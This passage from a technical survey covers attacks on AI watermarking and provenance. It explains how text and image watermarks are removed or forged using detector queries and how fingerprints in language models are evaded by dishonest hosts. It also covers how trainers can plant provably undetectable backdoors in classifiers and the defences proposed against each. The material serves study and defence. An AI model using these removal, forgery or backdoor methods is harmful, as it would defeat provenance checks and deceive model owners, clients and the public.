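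A detector that answers only yes or no can still reveal its watermark. The attacker takes a marked image and changes it gradually, for example by turning its pixels grey, until the detector stops finding the mark. They then locate the detector's boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between the last image that was detected and the first that wasn't. Boundary points found in many directions show which way the boundary slopes. If the detector compares a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold, the number of boundary points needed to recover the whole mark grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At one boundary point per pixel and 20 queries per point, an image of 128 by 128 pixels would require roughly 330,000 queries.

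Quiring and colleagues list defences such as answering at random near the detector's decision boundary or watching for users who send many queries near it. They tested one that gives random answers whenever an image does not look like a normal variation of the original. In trials on 50 photographs, it stopped a standard removal attack when the limit on what counted as normal was well chosen, but failed when the limit was looser. They didn't design the attack for this defence, and they note that an attacker could exploit a limit that is too tight. Watching for suspicious queries is impossible if the detector runs on the attacker's own device.

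For text, the Meta and Maryland researchers measured how much each level of detail helps. The table gives the success rates for removal and forgery at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A removal succeeded if the detector missed a marked text, and a forgery succeeded if the detector flagged a rewritten human answer.

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery of Aaronson's rule, by swapping words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
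| Forgery of KGW, by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Removal of Aaronson's rule, by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal of KGW, by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |

An attacker can use a detector's detailed scores to forge watermarks routinely rather than by accident. A single overall probability reveals nearly as much, because the attacker can delete a word, resubmit the text and see how the probability changes. Yes-or-no answers mainly show someone removing a watermark when to stop, so they can make fewer changes.

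The low forgery rates for yes-or-no answers call for some caution. An attacker can keep submitting new texts until the detector flags one by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or 100 days at ten queries a day. The forger in these tests also started from human text, where a single edit hardly ever changes the answer. The image attacks suggest that it would be better to start from a marked text and edit it until it only just passes. If swapping one word then turns a yes into a no, the swap lowered the score. Against Unigram, such answers would gradually reveal the list of favoured words. They would be much less useful against a scheme that reads several preceding tokens, since each answer applies only when the same tokens precede the word.

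### Secret, limited or public detection

Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, complain that a number of recent proposals for watermarking language models don't specify who may add a mark or check for one. This leaves open whether an attacker can query a detector, and that access can raise the forgery rate from near zero to more than three quarters.

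Anthropic limits its text detector to approved organisations but plans to widen access. OpenAI, which began watermarking text in October 2026, has also restricted its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. It gives the watermark's limitations as one reason, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. For example, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from around 92% to 66%.

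OpenAI made the opposite choice for images and audio. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a checking tool that anyone can use, with an interface for automated queries since July. Journalists can check a suspicious picture themselves, but attackers can also submit altered pictures and study the results. How much attackers learn depends on how many queries OpenAI allows and how much detail the tool returns.

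A secret detector avoids this problem, but then only the provider can check for its watermark. Rate limits are a reasonable compromise if the provider also returns only yes or no and can stop people from opening many accounts. Without that limit on accounts, an attacker can use ten accounts with 100 queries each in place of one account with 1,000.

### Releasing half of the watermark

The Meta and Maryland researchers propose publishing a detector for only half of the watermark. Meta's TextSeal watermark already switches at random between two keys, so the provider would publish one and keep the other private. A forger who uses the public detector raises the score under the public key, but the score under the private key does not change.

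The provider can test for this imbalance. In an untouched text, each token is as likely to score higher under one key as under the other, so the differences between the two scores should add up to roughly zero. To judge whether the total is suspiciously large, the provider randomly flips the signs of the individual differences many times and counts how often the new total is at least as large. If this almost never happens, somebody has probably tampered with the text.

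The test catches most careless forgeries. The researchers also tried a forger who knew about the test, could see every token's public score, and stopped at a moderate score to avoid being flagged. A forgery succeeded if the provider's detector, using both keys, accepted it and the tampering test did not flag it. At most 44.7% of these forgeries succeeded. The researchers call the provider's liability "real but bounded", but a success rate of nearly half is high when the result may decide whom to blame. Returning only yes or no from the public detector would reduce the danger far more than the second key does.

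The public detector accepted 99.9% of the same forgeries. A newspaper that relied on it would have to ask the provider for the private result, but a public detector was supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. The test also detects only people who used the public key. Somebody who edits a genuine text without consulting a detector lowers both scores equally, and an attacker who has learned the rule from marked text raises both together, so the imbalance doesn't appear in either case.

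Digital signatures hidden in the text, as in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, stop anyone without the signing key from putting the mark on a new text, but the mark does not survive ordinary editing. A construction published in February 2026 can find a mark in a text with some words replaced and also identify the original, so that people can compare the two. It would not cover the leaflet, because the person who altered it deleted a word instead of replacing one.

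### Signed metadata

For files, providers have a better defence against forgery. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets them attach a signed note recording where a file came from. Claude adds these notes to the images it produces, and Anthropic offers a free public checker. Publishing such a checker is safe because it needs only the public key. As long as the signature scheme is secure, even unlimited queries won't help an attacker forge a signed note.

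The weakness is that a file can lose its note. OpenAI lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. Plain text has no metadata to hold a note, so C2PA cannot be used for an essay or a post. A valid note also shows only that the company's system made or processed the file. If a person gives Claude a misleading chart and asks for it in another format, the result carries a genuine Anthropic credential even though the chart is still misleading.

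OpenAI's images carry both signed C2PA metadata, which gives detailed information, and a SynthID watermark, in case the metadata is lost. Using both makes it harder to remove every trace of an image's origin, but no harder to forge the watermark. An image with a forged watermark and no signed metadata looks just like a screenshot of a genuine one. If a checker accepts either signal as proof of origin, a forger can ignore the signature and attack the watermark. Checkers should therefore report the two separately, and anyone deciding whether to blame a company for an image should give much more weight to a valid signature than to a watermark alone.

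## How are marks inside a model attacked, and what does an ownership claim prove?

A company may need to show where a model came from, just as it may for an image or a text. In 2024, people compared the answers of Llama3-V with those of an open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and concluded that Llama3-V was derived from it without credit. Llama3-V's makers withdrew it. In the same year, an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, an internal model that its developer had shared privately with early users. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases as reasons for developing a reliable test of a model's origin.

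Often the owner can only send questions to the suspect model, so most methods look for questions that a copy answers differently from any other model. The owner then has to convince a third party, such as a judge.

### A mark made of wrong answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, teach an image classifier a secret set of wrong answers. Technically this is a backdoor, although here the owner plants it and it does no harm. The scheme works like this:

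1. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures, called triggers, and picks a random label for each. The label of one picture, for example, is "automobile".
2. The owner publishes a dated cryptographic commitment to every picture and label.
3. The owner trains the model on ordinary photographs, mixing a couple of triggers into each batch.
4. In a dispute, the owner shows the triggers to a judge. The judge checks that they match the commitments, that the labels really are wrong, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of them.

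On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers and an unmarked model did so for 7. Both were about 93% to 94% accurate on ordinary photographs. The triggers are abstract pictures, and if an unrelated model picks one of the ten classes at random for each, the chance that it matches at least 90 of the 100 chosen labels is below one in 10⁷⁷.

Adi and colleagues define three security games. The attacker wins the first by turning the marked model into an equally accurate one that fails the judge's check. He wins the second by passing off the owner's published commitments as his own. In the third, he registers triggers in advance and wins if a model he has never seen passes the check.

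They prove the scheme secure in all three games, assuming that the commitment scheme is secure. The proof also assumes that nobody can remove the backdoor in much less time than it takes to train a new model. Their evidence for this came from fine-tuning, or training the finished model further. A further assumption is that a model labels meaningless pictures at random.

Once the owner shows the triggers to a judge, they can't rely on them again, because anyone who learns the triggers can train a copy of the model to respond to them differently. The owner can keep several sets in reserve. Adi and colleagues also sketch a zero-knowledge proof that would keep the triggers secret, but they leave a practical version as an open problem.

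A fingerprint uses behaviour that the model already has. A copy tends to share the original's adversarial examples, so the owner can search for altered photographs that fool the model and its copies but not independently trained models. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and the owner can wait until there is a dispute to do the search. A related method, dataset inference, tests whether the suspect model responds differently to the owner's training images than to public ones.

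### Five parties

| Party | What they want | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | To show that a suspect model is a copy | Plant a mark or find a fingerprint |
| Thief | To use the copy without getting caught | Edit the weights, retrain, filter questions, alter answers |
| Honest rival | To keep an independently trained model | Little, since the triggers are secret |
| Judge | To tell copies from independent models | Query both models, train others for comparison, set the threshold |
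| Lying accuser | To win a claim over a rival's model | Choose the triggers and register them early |

Designers have mostly tested their watermarking schemes against people who steal models. A judge also needs to know how often the test wrongly identifies an honest competitor's model as stolen, and whether an accuser can deliberately raise that rate.

### Thieves who edit or retrain

In Adi and colleagues' tests, a mark planted from the start of training survived fine-tuning on the same kind of photographs. *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that scheme and ten others against a much wider range of attacks. The study counted an attack as successful if the mark fell below the judge's threshold and the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

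They set each threshold so that an unmarked model would pass about 5% of the time. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 15 matching triggers out of 100, compared with 10 expected by chance. Even with thresholds this easy to meet, none of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. Removing the marks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet.

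Some attacks edit the stolen weights, for instance by fine-tuning them, pruning them (setting some to zero) or adding noise. Together, such edits removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet. The DeepSigns scheme reads its mark from particular neurons, so a thief can defeat it by reordering the neurons without changing the model's answers.

Retraining on the model's outputs worked even better. The thief takes a free model trained for another task and trains it on ordinary photographs, using the stolen model's answers as labels. These photographs don't include the triggers, so the new model learns to classify photographs but rarely learns the secret answers. With label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, this attack removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

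On ImageNet, the retraining took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. It needed at least 500,000 photographs but no labels.

Adi and colleagues' theorem covers only thieves who work much faster than a full training run, so this attack may fall outside it. Adi and colleagues mention that they could have limited the attacker's access to correct labels instead of his time, and say they chose time because cryptographic proofs usually limit time. For image classifiers this was the wrong choice, because a thief can easily afford $43 of computing but lacks correct labels, which the stolen model supplies.

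### Accusers who prepare for models that don't exist yet

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a common protocol that fits most of these schemes. The accuser submits a model, a set of triggers with labels, and a dated commitment to all of it. The judge checks four things:

1. The accuser's own model gives the chosen labels.
2. The suspect model gives enough of them to pass a threshold.
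3. The commitment matches what the accuser submitted.
4. The commitment is older than any that the suspect registered.

A lying accuser can pass all four checks against a model that nobody stole. He trains several models on data similar to a rival's, then alters ordinary photographs until they fool all of his models. He registers these photographs as triggers before the rival releases an independent model. Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, so the rival's model will probably make the same mistakes. If it does, the judge will take it for a copy.

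Adi and colleagues' proof should have ruled this out, since it is their third game. But when the pictures have correct labels, the proof relies on the model's average accuracy, and an accuser who chooses the pictures will choose unrepresentative ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six schemes, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps. The next table shows the results for Adi and colleagues' scheme when the accuser and the rival used different data and different model designs. The judge sets the thresholds by measuring how many triggers independent models and real copies match. The middle threshold averages the two groups' scores, and the strict one is the lowest score of any real copy.

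| Innocent model | Triggers matched | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet classifier (ten classes) | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

False ownership claims succeeded against all six schemes at the middle threshold and five of the six at the strict one. Once the accuser had trained their own models, making a set of triggers took under 20 minutes. The accuser's model could also be less accurate than the one they claimed. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim ownership of one with 86.3%.

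The timestamp doesn't expose this fraud because it is genuine and shows only that the accuser chose the triggers before the rival's model existed, not how he chose them. It does stop a simpler fraud, in which the accuser studies the rival's model and then builds triggers to fit it. But Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model whose owner had registered a timestamp, so even the simpler fraud would work for models already in use.

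The most practical remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If these models also respond as a stolen copy would, the judge rejects the claim. This check still needs timestamps, because an accuser who has seen the rival's model can make triggers that work only on that model. The judge should also limit or charge for disputes, so that nobody can learn about the comparison models through repeated claims.

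Another remedy is for the judge to choose the triggers. With fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute arises, but a model has to learn a planted mark's triggers before its release, so every owner would have to involve the judge for every model. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure would not be enough for a planted mark, because it cannot show that he picked the starting pictures honestly.

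Rivals can do little to protect themselves. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained the innocent CIFAR-10 model, the share of matching triggers fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the middle threshold. The model also lost about three percentage points of accuracy, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

The same fraud works on fingerprints for language models, even when the judge can read the weights. *SELF* (2025) attacks HuRef, which calculates a fingerprint from a model's weights and a set of input tokens. An accuser who holds Llama2-7B can choose tokens that make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B appear to be derived from it, without changing either model. *FIT-Print* (2025) also finds existing fingerprints vulnerable to false claims, and proposes fingerprints designed to match a target fixed in advance.

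*iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone who has a model's weights can compute a fingerprint from them, so a fingerprint doesn't identify the owner. It therefore trains a mark derived from a private key into the model. The key shows who planted the mark, but the judge still needs a date, because a thief could have planted his own mark in a stolen copy.

### Marks in weights that anyone can edit

Anyone who holds a model's weights can generate text without the watermark if it is only added during sampling. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the watermark into the weights so that it also shows up in the text.

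The last layer of a language model can add a fixed number, called a bias, to the score of each token. The scheme adds a small random amount to every bias, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. These amounts are the secret key. An amount of 0.5 makes a token about 1.65 times as likely relative to an unchanged one. To check a text, the detector adds up the secret amounts for each distinct token in it. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text.

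In the removability game, the attacker receives the marked model and returns a modified one. He wins if the detector finds no mark and the quality loss stays within a stated limit. The mark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning. In the theorem about weights, quality loss is the distance between the biases in the attacker's model and the original ones.

The theorem holds because the attacker doesn't know in which direction the mark moved the biases. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the mark moves them a distance of about ε√n, but an attacker who doesn't know the direction has to move them about εn/√(log n) to remove it. A change that large should ruin the model. For 50,000 tokens it is about 57 times as far as the mark moved them, though this figure is only a rough guide because the theorem concerns very large n.

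The theorem assumes, though, that an attacker who has seen the marked model has no better estimate of the original biases than the marked ones. Many language models have no biases in their last layer, which is the same as having biases of zero. If a company marked such a model this way, an attacker who knew the design could set the biases back to zero and recover the original exactly. An unmarked earlier version of the model would also give the attacker a better estimate of the original biases.

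The theorem about detection from text also covers only attackers who change nothing but the biases. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who could remove the mark by other edits could use the result to find suitable biases, but they leave the formal proof to later work.

Their experiments used two older models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with responses of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses. When an attacker added random noise as large as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε at 1, the responses scored zero for quality, and the detector still caught at least half of them. Random noise is a weak attack because the attacker makes no use of what ordinary text looks like. The proven guarantee also needs long texts, since at ε = 0.3 it means little below about 125 different tokens, and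 most of the responses had fewer than 100.

*OpenStamp* (2026) puts a mark in the weights that turn the model's internal state into token scores. It reports better detection than earlier methods and more resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. A judge would need those guarantees to know how often the test wrongly flags a model.

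### Fingerprints in language models

Most fingerprints planted in language models are secret questions to which the model has memorised the answers. Designers usually test whether they survive fine-tuning or merging, which averages the weights of two models. Results for the same fingerprint can differ completely between papers. *DNF* (2026) reports that Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme, still worked 100% of the time after further training. *KinGuard* (2026) found it unreliable, and in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) its success rate fell to zero on two small models after fine-tuning on French conversations. A survival rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the training data. *DNF* and *KinGuard* agree that fine-tuning erases another scheme, Chain & Hash.

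The newer fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) withstands merging but weakens with more fine-tuning. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect detection after merging two versions of a small Qwen model, in a test where an older fingerprint did no better than chance.

These are mostly changes that an honest user might make. Nasery and colleagues considered a dishonest host who sells access to the model. The host has the weights but no other model of the same quality, and knows how the fingerprinting method works but not its secret random choices. The host wants to give customers useful answers while failing the owner's test. Their attacks made all the fingerprint questions fail for eight of the ten schemes tested, 94% of the questions for the ninth and 65% for the tenth.

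The host can block the memorised answers without finding the secret questions. A model gives an answer it has memorised an abnormally high probability, so the host's software checks for this in the first few words, then blocks the most likely word and its spelling variants. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, this made every test fail and reduced the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 5%. If designers make the memorised answer less probable to avoid detection, fine-tuning erases it more easily. Other schemes use secret questions that look like gibberish, and the host can refuse any question to which a small language model assigns too low a probability.

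The scheme that held up best trains the model to write watermarked text on certain subjects, such as medicine, rather than to give fixed answers. The watermark leaked into other subjects, so the host could learn some of the favoured word pairs and suppress them. But 35% of the owner's questions still revealed the mark, which may be enough to support an ownership claim. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which presents a different fingerprint, requires only 22 positive responses out of 100. It derives this number from a chosen false positive rate and the worst error rate among three unmarked base models.

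Some designers still leave the dishonest host out of their threat models. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes a thief who may fine-tune, compress or prune the model and filter out suspicious questions. Its threat model doesn't mention a thief who alters the answers, even though the owner's test checks whether the answer begins with a fixed phrase. Nasery and colleagues had defeated tests of this kind ten months earlier.

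### What a match can prove

A match shows that the suspect model gives the accuser's predicted answers to the triggers more often than the judge would expect from an independent model. The strength of this evidence depends on the false-positive rate. At the 5% threshold that Lukas and colleagues used, an owner who tested 200 unrelated models would expect ten false matches.

Dataset inference can wrongly identify a rival's independently trained model as stolen, even if nobody lies. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an independent CIFAR-10 model scored as high as 90% on the measure that the judge uses, above the middle threshold of 81.4%. A model can score high because its training data is similar to the accuser's, and two companies can easily have similar data.

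A true match can also have an innocent explanation. Two companies that build on the same open model both inherit its marks, and a licence may allow this. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their responses, warns that similar responses don't establish copied weights, shared training data or a broken licence. The risk of a false match is highest when the model's real source is not among the candidates. *DistDNA* asks for supporting documents or evidence from the weights, a stated level of uncertainty, and a way for the accused to contest the result. An accused rival should at least be able to run the accuser's triggers on other models that the accuser could not have copied or trained.

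## Which limits on defences has cryptography proved?

An ownership test can fail because the accuser prepared a model in bad faith. Anyone who buys a model faces the same danger, yet most threat models for classifiers assume that whoever trained the model was honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has hidden a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

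### A signature as the trigger

The company can build such a backdoor from any digital signature scheme:

1. It generates a secret signing key and a public checking key.
2. It adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check splits each input into two parts and treats the second part as a signature on the first.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers as before. If it is valid, the check replaces the answer with whatever the company wants.
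4. To use the backdoor, the company signs the first part of an input and writes the signature over the second part.

The second part should consist of details that nobody looks at, such as the last bits of a photograph's colour values. A 512-bit signature, which is a common length, fits into 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph and changes each by at most one step.

A tester using queries can find the backdoor only by sending an input that carries a valid signature, which the tester would have to forge. So if no efficient attacker can forge a signature, no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

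The forger in that game also sees genuine signatures, so a bank that caught a hundred doctored applications still couldn't produce a new one. This makes the backdoor more durable than the trigger-based ownership marks in the previous section.

The proof of undetectability covers only black-box tests. An auditor who reads the weights might notice a part of the network that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and her co-authors show that a four-layer network can perform some of these checks. They think a trainer could perhaps disguise such a check, but they don't prove it.

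Fine-tuning may not help the bank either. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can rewrite any network, by adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that it gives the same answers and gradient descent never changes its weights. The proof doesn't cover other ways of editing the weights.

### When the auditor sees every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an auditor with full access cannot detect the backdoor in two simple kinds of network. One is a classifier built on random Fourier features, with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random number. Training leaves g and b fixed and sets only how much each unit counts towards a final score, whose sign is the classifier's answer.

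A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each list of random weights g so that the product g·k is always close to halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. This also reverses the sign of the score, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To anyone without k, these weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as some standard problems about arbitrary lattices. If those problems are hard, an efficient auditor learns nothing useful from the weights, the training data or the random numbers used in training.

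The trainer plants the backdoor by tampering only with the randomness, and otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A cryptographic proof of training would therefore not expose the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. This helps a client who only rents computing power, but the problem is harder for one who also relies on the company to design the training.

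This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version because the same k works on every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find k, then use it on other inputs.

The other white-box construction applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights and a more common type of unit, and relies on a different hardness assumption. Neither construction covers the large networks in current use, whose layers are all trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent.

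In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version with ordinary Python libraries. With well-chosen settings, the key reversed at least 99.9% of answers, and standard statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor. But each input had at most 128 numbers, and they don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size.

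### What this means for robustness audits

Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, but a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby, but no efficient audit can tell this classifier from an honest one. Their probabilities of passing any such audit differ by at most a negligible amount.

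A verifier that never issues a false certificate must refuse to certify the backdoored classifier. If it can't distinguish that classifier from honest ones, it must also refuse nearly every honest classifier that the same method produces. For random Fourier features, this applies to every efficient verifier, including those that examine the weights. For the signature backdoor, it applies to verifiers that only query the classifier.

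Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because its certificates hold for any base classifier, even one built by an attacker. It can therefore disable a backdoor without detecting it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Adding noise to a photograph scrambles the last bits of its colour values, so a signature hidden there no longer passes the check. The 2022 paper proves that averaging a classifier's outputs over nearby inputs disables any trigger much smaller than the noise. The averaged classifier stays accurate if the true labels vary smoothly enough. But a trainer who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or add error correction so that the signature survives the noise.

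A trainer can also defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trainer who wants to harm one particular person can make the model give wrong answers for every input close to that person's data. Smoothing then averages over wrong answers, while the model's average accuracy hardly changes.

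The remedy is to query the model on random inputs that appear unrelated to the one in question. Suppose, for example, that the true rule is to multiply a number by 7 and take the remainder after division by 101. The model is wrong on 10% of the numbers from 0 to 100, and the trainer has made sure that 20 is one of them. To find the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the model about 50 and about 70, which is 20 + 50. The correct answers are 47 and 86, and their difference, 39, is the correct answer for 20.

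Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so it is a bad input only 10% of the time, wherever the trainer put the bad inputs. Both answers are therefore right at least 80% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compares this kind of defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

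The method depends on the structure of the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for labels close to a linear or polynomial function, where the user can correct one answer at a time. They also show how to produce a whole clean model when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. They assume nothing about the suspect model that the user cannot check. They guarantee that the corrected answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The answer can still be wrong for a particular person, as with any model that is accurate only on average.

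For photographs or text, nobody knows how to combine the answers to random questions in this way. The label "cat" for one picture is not the difference between the labels for two others.

The bank can remove the signature backdoor more simply by training a new model on the suspect model's answers to applications from its own files. Those applications don't contain valid signatures, so the suspect model answers them exactly as the clean classifier would, and the new model doesn't learn the signature check. But it learns any errors the suspect model makes on ordinary applications, and the bank needs the skill to train it. Thieves use much the same method to remove the ownership mark from a stolen model.

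### Detecting a bad input or answering it well

A defender with an honestly trained model can still receive malicious inputs. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether it is easier to detect such inputs or to answer them correctly. In their game, the defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender must raise an alarm if the model would get too many of them wrong. In mitigation, the defender may instead compute new answers using private information and fresh data.

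For classification, they prove that a task allows one kind of defence exactly when it allows the other. Each input has only one correct answer, so a defender who can produce good answers can compare them with the published model's answers and raise an alarm if the two often differ. This doesn't contradict the removal of undetectable backdoors, because in that setting the attacker trained the model.

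For tasks with many correct answers, such as writing text, two good answers can differ, so a difference between answers does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input of level n is another input of level n + √n or higher. For example, an input of level 10,000 requires an answer of level 10,100 or higher. Reaching a high level takes many training examples. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

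The attacker feeds the model's answers back into it until the model fails, then sends an encrypted version of the input that caused the failure. The defender can't tell that this input is unusually hard. But the attacker can only get slightly beyond the model's limit, so if training took K examples, the defender needs only about √K more to answer correctly. For a model trained on a million examples, that is roughly 1,000.

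The construction assumes a special form of homomorphic encryption, short zero-knowledge proofs and a strong kind of signature. It is highly artificial, and it doesn't show that jailbreaks are undetectable or that a language model can answer them safely. A revised version from October 2026 proves a similar result with extra computing time in place of extra data. This is at least consistent with the AI industry's practice of using more computation when a model answers, though the proof concerns only the constructed task.

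### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) compares three schemes that earlier researchers had mostly studied separately. Each is a game between Alice and Bob, who both have limited computing power. "Watermark" here means a trigger-based ownership mark in a classifier, so the theorem doesn't cover watermarks in generated text. Strong robustness is impossible for those under the assumptions discussed earlier.

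| Scheme | What happens | The scheme works if |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice trains a model and gives it to Bob with a batch of questions, which he answers | Bob gets too many wrong and can't tell the questions from ordinary ones, but somebody with Alice's budget could answer them well without her model |
| Adversarial defence | Bob trains a model and shows it to Alice, who sends questions; Bob may raise an alarm | Bob seldom raises it for ordinary questions, but does so when his model gets many of Alice's wrong |
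| Transferable attack | Alice sends questions without seeing Bob's model | Bob gets too many wrong, however he trained his model, and can't tell the questions from ordinary ones |

In the watermark game, Bob is a thief. If he could answer the questions correctly or recognise them, he could hide the theft. An honest rival should be able to answer them correctly, because otherwise the test would identify everyone as a thief.

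The theorem states that at least one of these schemes exists for every classification task that an algorithm can learn within a given budget. The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice prepares a model and questions, as she would for a watermark. Half the time, Bob receives her questions and scores by answering them well or raising an alarm. Otherwise, he receives ordinary questions and scores by answering them well without raising an alarm. He also scores if Alice's model is inaccurate. Each player chooses from a finite list of programs, so by a classic theorem of game theory, each has a best random mixture of programs to play.

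If Bob's average score under best play is high, his mixture scores well on average whatever Alice sends. He can turn it into a defence by training an accurate model of his own and publishing it. When questions come in, he answers them with both the published model and the mixture. He raises an alarm if the mixture does, or if the two sets of answers often differ.

If his average score is low, Alice can produce questions that Bob can neither answer nor recognise. If somebody with a budget equal to Alice's, which is larger than Bob's, could answer them without her model, she has a watermark. If nobody with that budget could, she has a transferable attack.

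Running a mixture of programs takes roughly the square of the budget needed for one of them. From this, Głuch and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that a defender facing an attacker with a budget of T steps should need about T² steps to build a defence, if one exists. For example, a defender would need about a trillion steps against an attacker who can run a million.

### Encryption supplies the third case

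Głuch and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption to construct a transferable attack. It is not obvious that such attacks exist, because one might expect harder questions to be easier to spot. The task is to classify points on a circle by which side of a hidden line through the centre they lie on. Half of the points arrive unencrypted and half encrypted. Bob can answer the encrypted ones by running his classifier on them without decrypting them.

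Alice learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it, and encrypts it. To hide what she is doing, she sends an ordinary unencrypted point half the time. Suppose Alice's classifier has an error rate of 1%, and Bob, with greater but still limited resources, gets his down to 0.1%. Alice chooses from the 1% of the circle nearest the line, where Bob's errors are concentrated, so he gets about 10% of those points wrong. Since she sends them only half the time, his overall error rate is about 5%, 50 times his usual rate. He can't tell that he is being tested, because encryptions of easy and hard points look alike.

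Alice needs a smaller budget than Bob for this attack. But each encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers, so the example isn't strictly the kind of classification task that the theorem covers.

Głuch and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any task with a transferable attack produces two sources of data that differ greatly but that nobody within a certain limit on computing power can tell apart. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, so simple tasks don't have these attacks. If the possible rules belong to a sufficiently limited class, the defender can withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

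### Robustness that depends on the attacker's limits

Certified defences usually rule out even adversarial examples that no real attacker could find. For practical encryption, cryptographers require security only against attackers with limited computing power, since an unlimited attacker could break nearly all of it by trying every key. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that classifiers can also benefit from this weaker requirement.

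As in the earlier game for keyed classifiers, the attacker may send queries and wins by making a small change to an input that causes a wrong answer. Garg and colleagues take a task with a vulnerable classifier and attach to every input a short signature and the public key that verifies it. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so an attacker can't replace it with their own without making a large change.

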